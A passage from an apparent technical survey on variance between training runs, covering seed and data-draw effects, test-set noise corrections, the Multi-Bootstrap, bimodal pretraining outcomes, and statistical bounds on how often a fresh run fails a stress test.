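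The 48% is uncertain because it rests on three data draws. A standard deviation estimated from three normal values has a 95% interval from about half to six times the estimate. The evidence that the data draw matters more on harder tasks is a standard deviation of 26 points on Indeed, compared with 10 on each of the other two. If the true values were equal, a gap this large between two tasks would still appear more than one time in ten. The five earlier runs on Indeed, which used other data, add some further support, since they averaged 53% while the grid averaged 29%.

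Repeated runs can understate the chance of failure if they train on subsamples of a single batch instead of independent draws. When Sahu and Pandey used such subsamples on the Indeed dataset, the standard deviation between runs was 18 points instead of 36. None of the 24 subsampled runs scored below 10%, while 3 of the 10 runs on independent draws did. The exact two-sided 95% intervals for the failure probability are 0 to 14.2% for the subsamples and 6.7% to 65.2% for the independent draws. The intervals overlap, but if both methods were equally likely to produce a bad run, all three bad runs would fall among the ten independent draws only 2% of the time. A developer who had used subsamples would have put the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure probability at 11.7%, while independent draws suggest a probability of about 30%.

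The subsamples didn't reveal the failures because they all came from one batch, which evidently contained enough of the right examples. The batch's quality plays the same role as h in the correlation formula. Resampling can show how a model depends on individual examples within a batch, but it can't produce the batch the developer would have collected in another week.

Sahu and Pandey describe the ten runs on Indeed as bimodal, with one cluster near 9% and another near 80%. They write that Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, "rejects unimodality". The test's p-value was 0.07, too high to reject a single peak at the usual 5% level. A comparison of fitted curves did favour two clusters, but it assumed that each cluster is normally distributed. Under that assumption, scores that pile up near zero can make a second cluster look necessary. Two clusters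 are plausible, but ten runs are too few to establish whether they exist.

The size of the spread is less doubtful, and it undermines the common practice of comparing single runs. Sahu and Pandey assumed a standard deviation of 30 points, about what they had measured for clicks at a position, and a real improvement of 7.7 points, which is typical of published gains. Under these assumptions, comparing one run of each method would rank the worse method first between 33% and 44% of the time. Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly because the websites and the training system are proprietary. The variance components may also not carry over to other models, since in a small test on a second agent, a similar repair that taught it to click at a given position worked much more consistently.

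### When the seed outweighs the data

The following month, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) reported in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* that changing the seed affected scores more than any change they had made to the data or training recipe. They were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek and had spent several weeks building better training sets because the scores were not improving. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set both the starting weights of the added layers and the data order. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points.

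This is consistent with the result on Indeed. The changes to the data were deliberate revisions of one large collection, with more than 59,000 reasoning examples, whereas each draw for the computer-use agent was a small new batch, which can easily lack the examples that matter.

Variance components also depend on the behaviour being measured. In the same three models, 10%, 41% and 3% of answers lacked the requested final line, so the seed affected how well the models followed instructions even more than it affected their accuracy. Yet the typical reasoning trace was entirely in Greek in all three. A variance estimate for accuracy therefore can't be used for another behaviour, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests.

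### Which sources have to vary

An upper bound on p, the probability that a fresh run fails, covers only the sources of variation that were redrawn for each test run. If the developer will retrain with only the seed changed, new seeds are enough, and Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that hardware noise then adds little variation, at least for networks trained from scratch on similar machines. If the developer will retrain on newly collected data, each test run needs its own dataset, collected the same way. If the developer will also repeat the hyperparameter search, each test run needs its own search.

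The number of runs that count towards the bound depends on the source of variance with the fewest independent draws. Suppose three data draws, each trained with eight seeds, produce 24 acceptable models. If all 24 runs were independent, the chance p that a fresh run fails would be at most 11.7% with 95% confidence. But runs on the same data may resemble each other, and a bound for retraining on new data that holds however strong the resemblance can count only one run per data draw. With three acceptable runs, that bound is 63% at the same confidence.

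A grid is therefore suited to finding where the variance comes from, but not to computing a bound. For the bound, the developer should give every run a new data draw, a new seed and a new hyperparameter search, so that 24 runs are 24 independent trials. New seeds take no extra work and new data may take little, but repeating a search of 200 trials multiplies the compute for each run by about 200. A developer without that much compute can fix the hyperparameters, provided the claim covers only retrainings that keep the same settings.

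## Separating differences between models from noise in the test

A model's score on a stress test depends partly on which items the test contains. Two models with the same failure rate θ over all possible inputs will usually fail different numbers of items on a test of 200. Scores therefore vary somewhat between runs even if training always produces equally good models. An evaluator has to allow for this noise when estimating how much θ varies between runs or how often it exceeds the threshold τ.

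### How much of the spread is real

Suppose an evaluator tests each model on its own random sample of m items. For a given θ, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so the observed failure rate θ̂ has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/m. By the law of total variance, the variance across runs is

Var(θ̂) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/m.

The first term is the real difference between models. The second is noise, which shrinks as the test gets longer.

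For example, suppose the test has 200 items, the models fail 5% of them on average, and their observed failure rates have a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. The noise has a variance of about 0.05 × 0.95/200, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In squared points, noise accounts for 2.38 of the observed variance of 4.00, or nearly 60%. Subtracting the variances (standard deviations can't be subtracted directly) leaves 1.62, so the estimated standard deviation of the models' true failure rates is about 1.3 points.

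The remaining 1.3 points is uncertain when there are few runs. If ten models all had a θ of exactly 5%, noise alone would produce a spread of 2.0 points or more about 9% of the time. The subtraction can also give a negative variance. Evaluators usually report this as zero, but that doesn't prove the models are identical. With 2,000 items, the noise would fall to about 0.5 points.

### Runs on the wrong side of the threshold

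Noise also distorts a count of failed runs. With τ at 5%, a model fails a 200-item test if it gets more than ten items wrong. A model with a true θ of 4% will fail 18% of the time, and one with a true θ of 6% will pass 34% of the time.

Suppose every model from a pipeline has a θ of exactly 4%, so the probability p that a fresh run fails is zero. In ten runs, the evaluator should still expect almost two apparent failures, with an 86% chance of at least one. When most models are acceptable, false failures and false passes don't cancel out, because far more models can be wrongly failed than wrongly passed.

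The exact binomial bound still holds for how often a fresh run scores above τ on a fresh sample of 200 items, since that is what the evaluator counted, but it does not bound how often θ itself exceeds τ.

### Modelling the runs and the items together

A hierarchical model describes both levels of chance. Each run i draws a failure rate θ_i from a distribution over models, and the test then produces X_i failures:

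θ_i ~ Beta(a, b), X_i | θ_i ~ Binomial(m, θ_i).

The beta distribution is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean μ = a/(a + b) and variance μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). X_i then follows a beta-binomial distribution. In the example, a mean of 5% and a real standard deviation of 1.3 points give a ≈ 14.5 and b ≈ 275.5. The evaluator can calculate p as the share of the fitted beta distribution above τ, instead of counting runs.

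| Threshold τ | Runs with θ above τ | Runs that score above τ on 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96% | 81% |
| 8% | 1.8% | 6.4% |

With τ at 8%, a count of failed runs would overstate p more than threefold. If the evaluator could measure θ exactly, this pipeline would have about a one-in-three chance of producing the 59 clean runs needed to show that p is at most 5%. With a 200-item test, that chance falls to 2%. With τ at 3%, most models are bad, and the count understates p instead.

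The model also gives a corrected estimate for each run, (a + X)/(a + b + m). A run that fails 18 of 200 items has an observed rate of 9%, but its corrected estimate is 6.6%, because a rate that far above the average probably includes some bad luck. The probability that its θ is above 8% is a little over one in ten.

The evaluator has to estimate a and b from the runs, and a small number of runs gives imprecise estimates. A Bayesian analysis can put prior distributions on both and carry the uncertainty through to p. The result would still depend on the shape of the beta distribution, which has a single peak here. As with normal-theory tolerance limits, it can be badly wrong if the sample misses a separate group of much worse models.

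### When every run takes the same test

Evaluators usually give every model the same items, which changes the correction. Keller Jordan derives the appropriate one in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Let ε_j be the share of runs that fail item j. An unbiased estimate of Var(θ) is then

m/(m − 1) × [Var(θ̂) − (1/m²) Σ ε_j(1 − ε_j)],

where the sum runs over the m items. An item that every model fails, or that every model passes, adds nothing to the spread between runs.

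Suppose that 180 of the 200 items are so easy that no model ever fails them, and that half the models fail each of the other 20. The average failure rate is again 5%, but the noise variance is 1.25 squared points instead of 2.38. If the observed standard deviation is 2.0 points, the real standard deviation between models is about 1.7, and the binomial formula would underestimate it.

The missing 1.13 squared points are the variance of an error that all the runs share. If the sampled items happen to be unusually easy, every model scores higher. In the example, this shared error has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. It doesn't show in the spread between runs, and training more models doesn't reduce it. A simple beta-binomial model leaves it out, so an evaluator who tests every run on the same items needs a statistical model with one random effect for each run and another for each item,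 like the crossed design for seeds and data sets.

If the items are themselves the requirement, such as a fixed list of requests that a model must refuse, there is no need to correct for the choice of items. The measured θ is then exact, apart from any randomness in the model's outputs.

### Resampling seeds and examples

Sellam and colleagues developed a method for shared tests that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They pretrained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, and released all 25 models as the MultiBERTs. Testing them gives a grid of results with one column for each seed and one row for each test example. Their Multi-Bootstrap estimates how far the average score in this grid may be from the true average over all seeds and examples:

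1. Draw 25 seeds from the 25 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw test examples in the same way, as many as the test contains.
3. Score each drawn seed on the drawn examples, and average over the seeds.
4. Repeat many times. Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions. The spread of the averages estimates the error in the original one.

In each repetition, the method scores every seed on the same drawn examples, so it preserves the error that the runs share. If a researcher has fine-tuned each pretrained model several times, the method averages the fine-tuned models' scores within each pretraining seed.

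The procedure has two forms for comparing training methods. The paired form is for a change that researchers can apply to existing checkpoints. It uses the same drawn seeds and examples for the original and changed models. The unpaired form is for models trained separately. It uses the same examples for both groups but draws each group's seeds independently. If only one baseline model exists, Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the new method alone and reporting where the baseline falls, since the baseline's variance can't be estimated from one model.

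They demonstrated both forms on gender bias. A system built on BERT decided which person a pronoun referred to in sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between the system's choices and the actual share of women and men in each occupation. To reduce the bias, they continued training each of the 25 models on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The ranges before and after this training overlapped, but most seeds improved, and the paired test gave a p-value of 0.001.

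Sellam and colleagues then trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start, which lowered the correlation further, from 0.26 to 0.19. They got three different p-values for this second improvement from the unpaired test, depending on what they resampled.

| What the bootstrap redraws | Population the result describes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | New runs, same 60 occupations | 0.005 |
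| Examples only | Same trained models, new occupations | 0.053 |
| Both | New runs, new occupations | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds would have given strong evidence that training from the start was better, but only for these 60 occupations. The evidence that it would also be better for new models and new occupations is weak.

Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, measured how much resampling only the test cases can mislead. They retrained published systems for detecting cancer and outlining organs in scans, seven or ten times each, and compared runs of the same method. Resampling the test cases gave a p-value below 0.05 in 26 of 174 comparisons (15%), while a valid test of the training method would do so about 5% of the time. The comparisons are not independent, because each run appears in several of them.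 They also simulated a permutation test, which shuffles whole runs between two methods to see how often chance gives an equally large difference. It gave a p-value below 0.05 in 4.7% of cases.

The 26 significant results may still be correct about particular models, since two runs of the same method can really differ in how well they detect cancer in new patients.

Like the ordinary bootstrap, the Multi-Bootstrap cannot produce a kind of run that the sample lacks. If one pretraining run in twenty gives a bad model, there is a 28% chance that a sample of 25 seeds will include no bad models. Sellam and colleagues prove that their method works as the numbers of seeds and examples grow large, but the proof covers the average over seeds, not the tail. Even if all 25 models pass a stress test, the exact 95% upper bound on p, the chance that a fresh run fails, is 11%.

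The problem is worse with fewer runs. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) computed intervals from all 256 ways to resample four seeds. They point out that even if all four seeds favour the same method, a two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, cannot reach a p-value of 0.05. Their intervals leave out the uncertainty from a test set of only 31 photographs.

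### The case that the variance is harmless

Jordan argues that most of the variance between runs in ordinary image classification is noise in the test. The title of an earlier version of his paper called this variance "harmless and inevitable". He trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, changing only the seed. With 64 passes through the training data, average accuracy was 94.4%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.149 points on the 10,000 test images. After the correction for shared items, he estimated that it would be 0.033 points over all images of the same kind, so about 95% of the observed variance was noise.

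A second experiment supports this without relying on the formula. Jordan split the test images into two halves and found that the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Someone who trained many networks and kept the one with the best test score would therefore gain almost nothing on new images. This held only for long training. With four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test and about 0.52 after the correction.

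Jordan also shows why longer training doesn't eliminate the noise. Earlier work found that groups of identically trained networks tend to be calibrated. Among images that 30% of the networks call a cat, for example, about 30% are cats. If all the networks agreed on every image, they would all have to be right to be calibrated. Calibrated networks that make mistakes must therefore disagree on some images, and these disagreements cause scores on a finite test to vary.

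With two classes, the size of this effect follows directly. Suppose a share q of networks assigns an image to the first class, and a share q of such images really belongs there. A network is then wrong on these images with probability 2q(1 − q), while the variance between networks on each image is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaged over m images, the expected test-set variance is

(average error rate)/(2m) + (1 − 1/m) × Var(θ).

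With a 5% error rate and 10,000 images, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Across 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10, a prediction based on the first term closely matched the observed spread. For k classes, he proves only a lower bound on the variance, the error rate divided by mk. On CIFAR-10, this bound implies a standard deviation of at least 0.07 points, about half of what he observed. The noise is unavoidable only as long as networks are calibrated. Their calibration is an empirical finding that nobody has fully explained.

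For ordinary accuracy, the experiment also bounds the chance of an unusually low score more tightly than most developers will be able to. None of the 60,000 networks scored below 93%, so the 95% upper bound on the chance that a fresh run does so is about 0.005%.

### Where the harmless result stops

Jordan reports two exceptions, one of which is unstable fine-tuning. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The correction reduced the smaller model's standard deviation from 0.80 points to 0.21, but the larger model's only from 2.24 to 2.08. Most of the larger model's variance therefore came from real differences between the trained models, so training several and keeping the best does help here.

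The other exception is distribution shift, which matters more for stress tests. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on five sets of images.

| Test images | Real standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, shifted | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, shifted | 0.181 |
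| ImageNet-Sketch, shifted | 0.257 |

The variance on sketches was 58 times the variance on the validation set. A network that did well on one shifted set had little or no advantage on another. The strongest correlation was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, but one score accounted for only 14% of the variance in the other.

These spreads are still small in absolute terms, and a quarter of a point matters only if τ is very close to the average. But they are spreads in average accuracy on broad collections of images, and narrower tests can show much larger differences. Across McCoy and colleagues' hundred fine-tunings of BERT, accuracy on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped had a standard deviation of 17 points. Average accuracy was 19%, so noise alone would produce that spread only if the test had about five items.

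The MultiBERTs show the same contrast. The pronoun system's accuracy was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, for every pretraining seed, but the correlation that measured its bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Sellam and colleagues attribute some of that range to the final classifier and a large part to pretraining.

As with the skin-condition classifier, overall accuracy can stay stable while behaviour on a small share of inputs varies. Suppose one kind of input makes up one in 2,000 images, and half of all runs always fail on it while the other half never do. This split alone would give overall accuracy a standard deviation of only 0.025 points, less than the 0.033 that Jordan estimated for CIFAR-10. His result therefore can't rule out such a split, however many networks he trains, unless he tests that kind of input separately. "Harmless" fairly describes a new seed's effect on average accuracy on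 familiar data after long training, but that average doesn't measure how often a run fails a stress test.

### Image-generator scores in 2026

Even on a standard benchmark, the differences between runs can be real and large enough to matter. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) studies the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual score for image generators. FID compares 50,000 generated images with real ones using features extracted by a standard classifier, and a lower score is better. The binomial formula doesn't apply because FID is calculated for a whole set of images, not averaged over items. Dufour et al. measured the noise directly by training a generator 25 times and drawing ten sets of images from each copy.

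The average FID was 34.7. The standard deviation was 0.14 across scores for the same generator and 0.44 across the averages for different generators. Training differences account for roughly 91% of the variance of a single score, compared with about 5% in Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks. An error bar from repeatedly sampling one generator therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about the method.

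The same measurements show that hardware noise had little effect on the scores here. Dufour and colleagues trained 24 generators with every seed fixed, so that only the order of arithmetic on the GPUs differed. The final weights differed by about 5% to 6%, but the average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.047. Sampling noise alone would give about 0.038, since each average came from ten sets of images. In Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, by contrast, test accuracy varied almost as much from hardware noise as from new seeds.

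Larger generators and longer training didn't remove the variation. Across four model sizes and many checkpoints, the standard deviation between training runs stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the score, with a median of 1.3%. For a typical FID of 15, a single run has a 95% interval of ±0.38, while published methods often differ by only 0.1. Dufour and colleagues conclude that narrowing the interval to ±0.1 takes at least 25 training runs. Their formula gives 15, but 25 is the smallest number they plotted that meets the target.

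Comparing two methods takes more runs than either figure suggests, because both averages are uncertain. Narrowing the interval for the difference to ±0.1 takes about 30 runs of each method. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 takes about 60 runs of each, according to the power formula that Colas and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. These numbers apply to one family of generators and one score, and Dufour and colleagues caution that other models and measures may vary by different amounts.

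## Repeated language-model training and outcomes that fall into two groups

Most of the language-model experiments so far started from one pretrained model and repeated only the fine-tuning. Since 2024, several research teams have also repeated the pretraining, with models of up to seven billion parameters. Their runs mostly get similar scores on ordinary benchmarks. But on some narrower tests, runs of the same pipeline fall into two groups, one that succeeds and one that fails, and a small sample of runs can easily miss the failing group.

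### Ten models with seven billion parameters

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture, each on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points. The last two columns are averages over 21 checkpoints.

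| Benchmark | Mean final score | Standard deviation between seeds | 95% interval for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 70.1 | 0.21 | ± 0.93 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 42.7 | 0.45 | ± 0.83 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 39.7 | 0.80 | ± 2.74 |
| Big Bench Hard (mixed tasks) | 29.1 | 0.87 | ± 1.07 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.9 | 1.11 | ± 3.98 |
| COPA (cause and effect, 100 items) | 78.8 | 2.15 | ± 8.30 |
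| MMLU (exam questions), standard format | 25.9 | 0.57 | ± 0.72 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 37.5 | 0.22 | ± 0.79 |

The interval in the last column reflects only the choice of test items. Madaan and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as generally well below it, but they compare one standard deviation with an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. If we also multiply the standard deviations by 1.96, the spread between seeds is wider than the interval on five of the 14 measures they list, including TriviaQA, Big Bench Hard and standard MMLU. On the others, the spread can be smaller because all ten models were tested on the same items, so the error they share from the choice of items doesn't appear as variation between runs.

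In the standard format of MMLU, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model picks one letter. In the cloze format, the evaluator instead checks which option's text the model gives the highest probability. After 210 billion tokens, all the models were still close to chance in the standard format, although their cloze scores were above chance. Madaan and colleagues then trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its standard score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. The ten smaller runs stopped long before that point, so they don't settle whether different seeds make the jump at the same time.

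Madaan and colleagues recommend continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to an answer, because these have a much higher ratio of mean to standard deviation. On MMLU the ratio rises from 52 to 348. But the ratio can also be high when a model has learned nothing. If a model gives each of four options a probability of exactly 25% in every run, its score never varies and the ratio is infinite.

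### Fifty smaller runs and two outliers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, which gave ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. Accuracy, the information encoded in the models' representations, and the stages of training were mostly consistent between seeds.

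Two of the ten runs at the largest size were exceptions. They were the only runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. That alone is weak evidence, since an ordinary run can cross this threshold by chance, but they were also the only runs whose training loss suddenly spiked. Two bad runs in ten give an exact 95% interval for the failure probability of 2.5% to 56%. The 40 runs of smaller models had no outliers, but this doesn't establish that larger models are less reliable, because two bad runs placed at random among all fifty would be the same size 18% of the time.

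Van der Wal and colleagues also summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns every checkpoint to one of a few states. Stable runs moved through the states in order, while the two outliers returned to earlier ones. The outliers had begun to diverge long before their scores fell. However, reliable predictions of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping such runs on the basis of these predictions would save little training.

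Models trained from different seeds had similar accuracy but often chose different answers. Cohen's kappa between their multiple-choice answers, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, settled at about 0.5. If answers were spread evenly over four options, that would mean two models chose the same answer about 63% of the time.

Using five of the same ten seeds for each size, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full predictions for the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

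KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)],

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. Early in training the models became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, although each was still getting better at prediction. From about step 2,000 the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

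This suggests that scale makes predictions more consistent, at least up to 410 million parameters. The models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, their predictions differed more after training than before it. Stress tests often concern such uncommon content, so average convergence is limited reassurance. Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens of text. Their five seeds also include one of the two outliers, so their study is not independent evidence of how often pretraining goes wrong.

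### The same spread, called stable and noisy

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports large differences between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The paper proposes "Canon layers", small additions that pass information between neighbouring tokens. Allen-Zhu trained a standard model with eight seeds to find out which improvements would exceed the variation between seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by 3 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and by 1 to 3 on other tasks of this kind. On FDA and SWDE, which require a model to retrieve facts from documents, they varied by 9 and 8 points. The variation was still large when Allen-Zhu fixed the data order and changed only the starting weights.

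Much of the apparent disagreement with the ten larger models comes from how each paper reports the spread. The best and worst of eight normally distributed scores typically lie about 2.85 standard deviations apart. For the final scores of Madaan and colleagues' models, that implies gaps of about 1.1 points on PIQA, 1.5 on SIQA and 2.5 on ARC-C. Allen-Zhu reports variation of 1 to 3 points on these three tasks. HellaSwag is relatively stable in both papers. The large swings on FDA and SWDE have no counterpart in Madaan and colleagues' study.

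Training loss varies less between seeds than most task scores do. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), five seeds of a small model gave standard deviations of about 0.01 to 0.03 in the loss on most kinds of text, compared with 0.17 on BoolQ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos left open whether mixture-of-experts models vary more between seeds because they send each token through only some of their parts. In *Slicing and Dicing*, the mixture-of-experts model varied about as much as the ordinary one on text and less on BoolQ, but five runs of each are too few to answer this question.

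Differences between seeds that look small on a benchmark can still reverse a research finding. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested the claim that models need less text if they first train on an artificial language of nested brackets. They trained their smallest models with 48 combinations of natural language, artificial language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), using three seeds for each. The method helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for six, and had mixed results for the other 22. If each run were equally likely to show help or harm by chance, about three-quarters of the combinations would have mixed results, so the method probably has some real effect. But a single run would often have been misleading about a particular combination.

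Scores on narrow tests may also vary little between seeds in most cases but widely in a few. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the 3,264 cases it was 0.16 or more. The score also compresses results below chance, so accuracies of 0% and 50% differ by only 0.07. A split between seeds that guess and seeds that have consistently learned the wrong rule would barely show in the score.

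### Hundreds of runs of one task

Small samples can't show the shape of a distribution whose outcomes fall into two groups, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times to explain why some abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. One explanation is that an ability needs a model of a certain size. Another is that the jump is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit until every part of an answer is right. Zhao and colleagues propose that the chance of success rises gradually with model size, while any single run either succeeds or fails.

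The main test was addition. The models learned from numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. For each model size, the researchers trained 200 seeds to convergence on the training task. At many sizes, accuracy on the longer sums fell into a high and a low cluster. A second task, counting from one number to another, gave the same pattern with 250 seeds per size.

Researchers usually draw a scaling curve with one run per size. Suppose that 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A curve made from single runs has a 36% chance of jumping from failure to success, a 16% chance of falling from success to failure, and a 48% chance of showing the same outcome at both sizes. The most common outcome also switches abruptly from failure to success, although the probability of success has risen by only 20 percentage points. In the addition experiment, the most common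 accuracy jumped in this way while the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the starting weights it produces for models of different sizes aren't meaningfully related.

No run succeeded below a minimum model size. The cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once the addition models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (parallel units that relate tokens to each other), though most runs at those sizes still failed. A developer who trained only one model at such a size would probably conclude that the architecture could not do the task.

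Larger models did not always succeed more often. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the fall came from a rise in the failure probability p.

### Two clusters under a continuous measure

All-or-nothing scoring might have created the clusters, since one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked this by replacing accuracy with a continuous error,

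error = average over examples of the largest loss on any one token.

A token's loss changes smoothly with the probability the model gives that token, and so does the largest of a fixed set of losses. The addition models still formed two clusters. On the counting task the failed runs were more spread out, but they formed a wide bump even at a size where only a quarter of runs failed.

Pretraining a large model hundreds of times would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, randomized the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training the whole model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

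When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one group of models still scored near zero, while another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored about 25% or higher. The distribution of the models' average losses on their training text had a single smooth peak at every proportion, so a developer who monitored only that loss would not have seen the split.

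A larger version with 1.5 billion parameters had no cluster near zero on the 10% mixture. The paper's main text gives 80 runs for this model, but its appendix gives 20 for each mixture. With no failures, the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is 3.7% for 80 runs and 14% for 20. Either bound applies only to runs that start with new random weights in the replaced layers, not to runs that repeat the pretraining.

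A third experiment trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. English turns "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving the main verb's auxiliary, "does". A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The question examples in the training data fit both rules. On test sentences where the rules give different results, a model scores 100% if it follows the English rule and 0% if it follows the simpler one. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, while most models with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%. Adding layers thus replaced a moderate failure in most runs with a complete failure in a few. The six-layer models are a large improvement for an application that can tolerate 10% errors, but they are riskier for one that can tolerate 50%.

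The experiments used small models and mostly artificial tasks, so their failure rates don't apply to a commercial system. But the experiments do show that a pipeline can produce two separate groups of models that can't be told apart by their ordinary loss.

### How often a few runs miss the failures

The table shows the chance that a sample of independent runs contains no runs from the failure cluster, assuming that a fixed share of the pipeline's runs falls into it.

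| Share of runs that fail | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% | 6% | under 0.1% |

If 10% of runs fall in the failing cluster, a sample of three runs will miss it almost three times in four. An evaluator who then fits a normal curve to the successful runs will make a confident but wrong claim. Suppose the successful runs fail 3% of stress-test items on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, while one run in ten fails 60% of them. The next table gives the normal tolerance limit for a typical sample of only successful runs. In each case the evaluator would claim 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs stay below the limit.

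| Runs | Typical limit if no run fails | Chance that no run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 59% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 35% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 12% |

All four limits are wrong because only 90% of runs stay below them. With three runs, the method therefore fails at least 73% of the time, when it should fail at most 5% of the time. More runs make a clean sample less likely, but if one occurs, its limit is tighter and the mistake is more convincing. An evaluator using the fitted curve would estimate the chance of a failure rate above 10% at about 10⁻⁶⁸, when the true chance is 10%.

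A single failed run greatly raises the limit. If nine of ten models fail 3% of the items and the tenth fails 60%, the sample mean is 8.7%, the standard deviation is 18 points, and the limit rises from 4.2% to 61%. With one failure in five runs, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. The normal curve fits both samples poorly, but the evaluator can see that something is wrong only from the second.

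### Mixture models and the dip test

A mixture model allows for two groups from the start. If w is the share of runs in the failure cluster, the density of θ is

f(θ) = (1 − w) × f_S(θ) + w × f_F(θ),

where f_S and f_F describe the successful and failed runs. The usual fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It estimates how likely each run is to belong to each cluster, then uses those estimates to update w and the two curves. The fitted model can help when the threshold τ lies inside one of the clusters, because it gives the share of that cluster on each side.

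When τ lies in a wide gap between the clusters, the mixture model adds almost nothing to a count of failed runs. If k of n runs are in the failure cluster, the estimate of w is close to k/n, with binomial uncertainty. If no runs are in it, the best-fitting w is zero, and the data contain no information about where the failure cluster lies. If a normal curve is centred on a single failed run, the fit keeps improving as the curve's width shrinks to zero, so the software needs a minimum cluster width.

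Hartigan's dip test finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative distribution is closest to the observed one. The dip is the largest gap between the two. The test fell just short of significance for the ten runs of the computer-use agent. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the models' loss on MMLU for the 10% mixture and got a p-value below 0.001, which is strong evidence against a single peak.

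The dip test works poorly with few runs or a small second cluster. If the runs form two tight, well-separated clusters and the smaller one contains k of the n runs, the dip is about k/(2n). A single-peaked distribution can produce a dip of roughly 0.47/√n or more by chance 5% of the time. If the smaller cluster contains 10% of the runs, the dip is about 0.05, which is significant only with roughly 90 runs or more. A single failed run is never significant, however extreme, because it gives a dip of only 1/(2n), the smallest value possible. The two outliers among the ten largest PolyPythias models could not have produced a significant result either.

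Developers rarely need the test to show that a pipeline can fail, because one run above τ is enough. A non-significant result is weak evidence that the outcomes form a single cluster unless the sample is large.

### Extrapolating the tail

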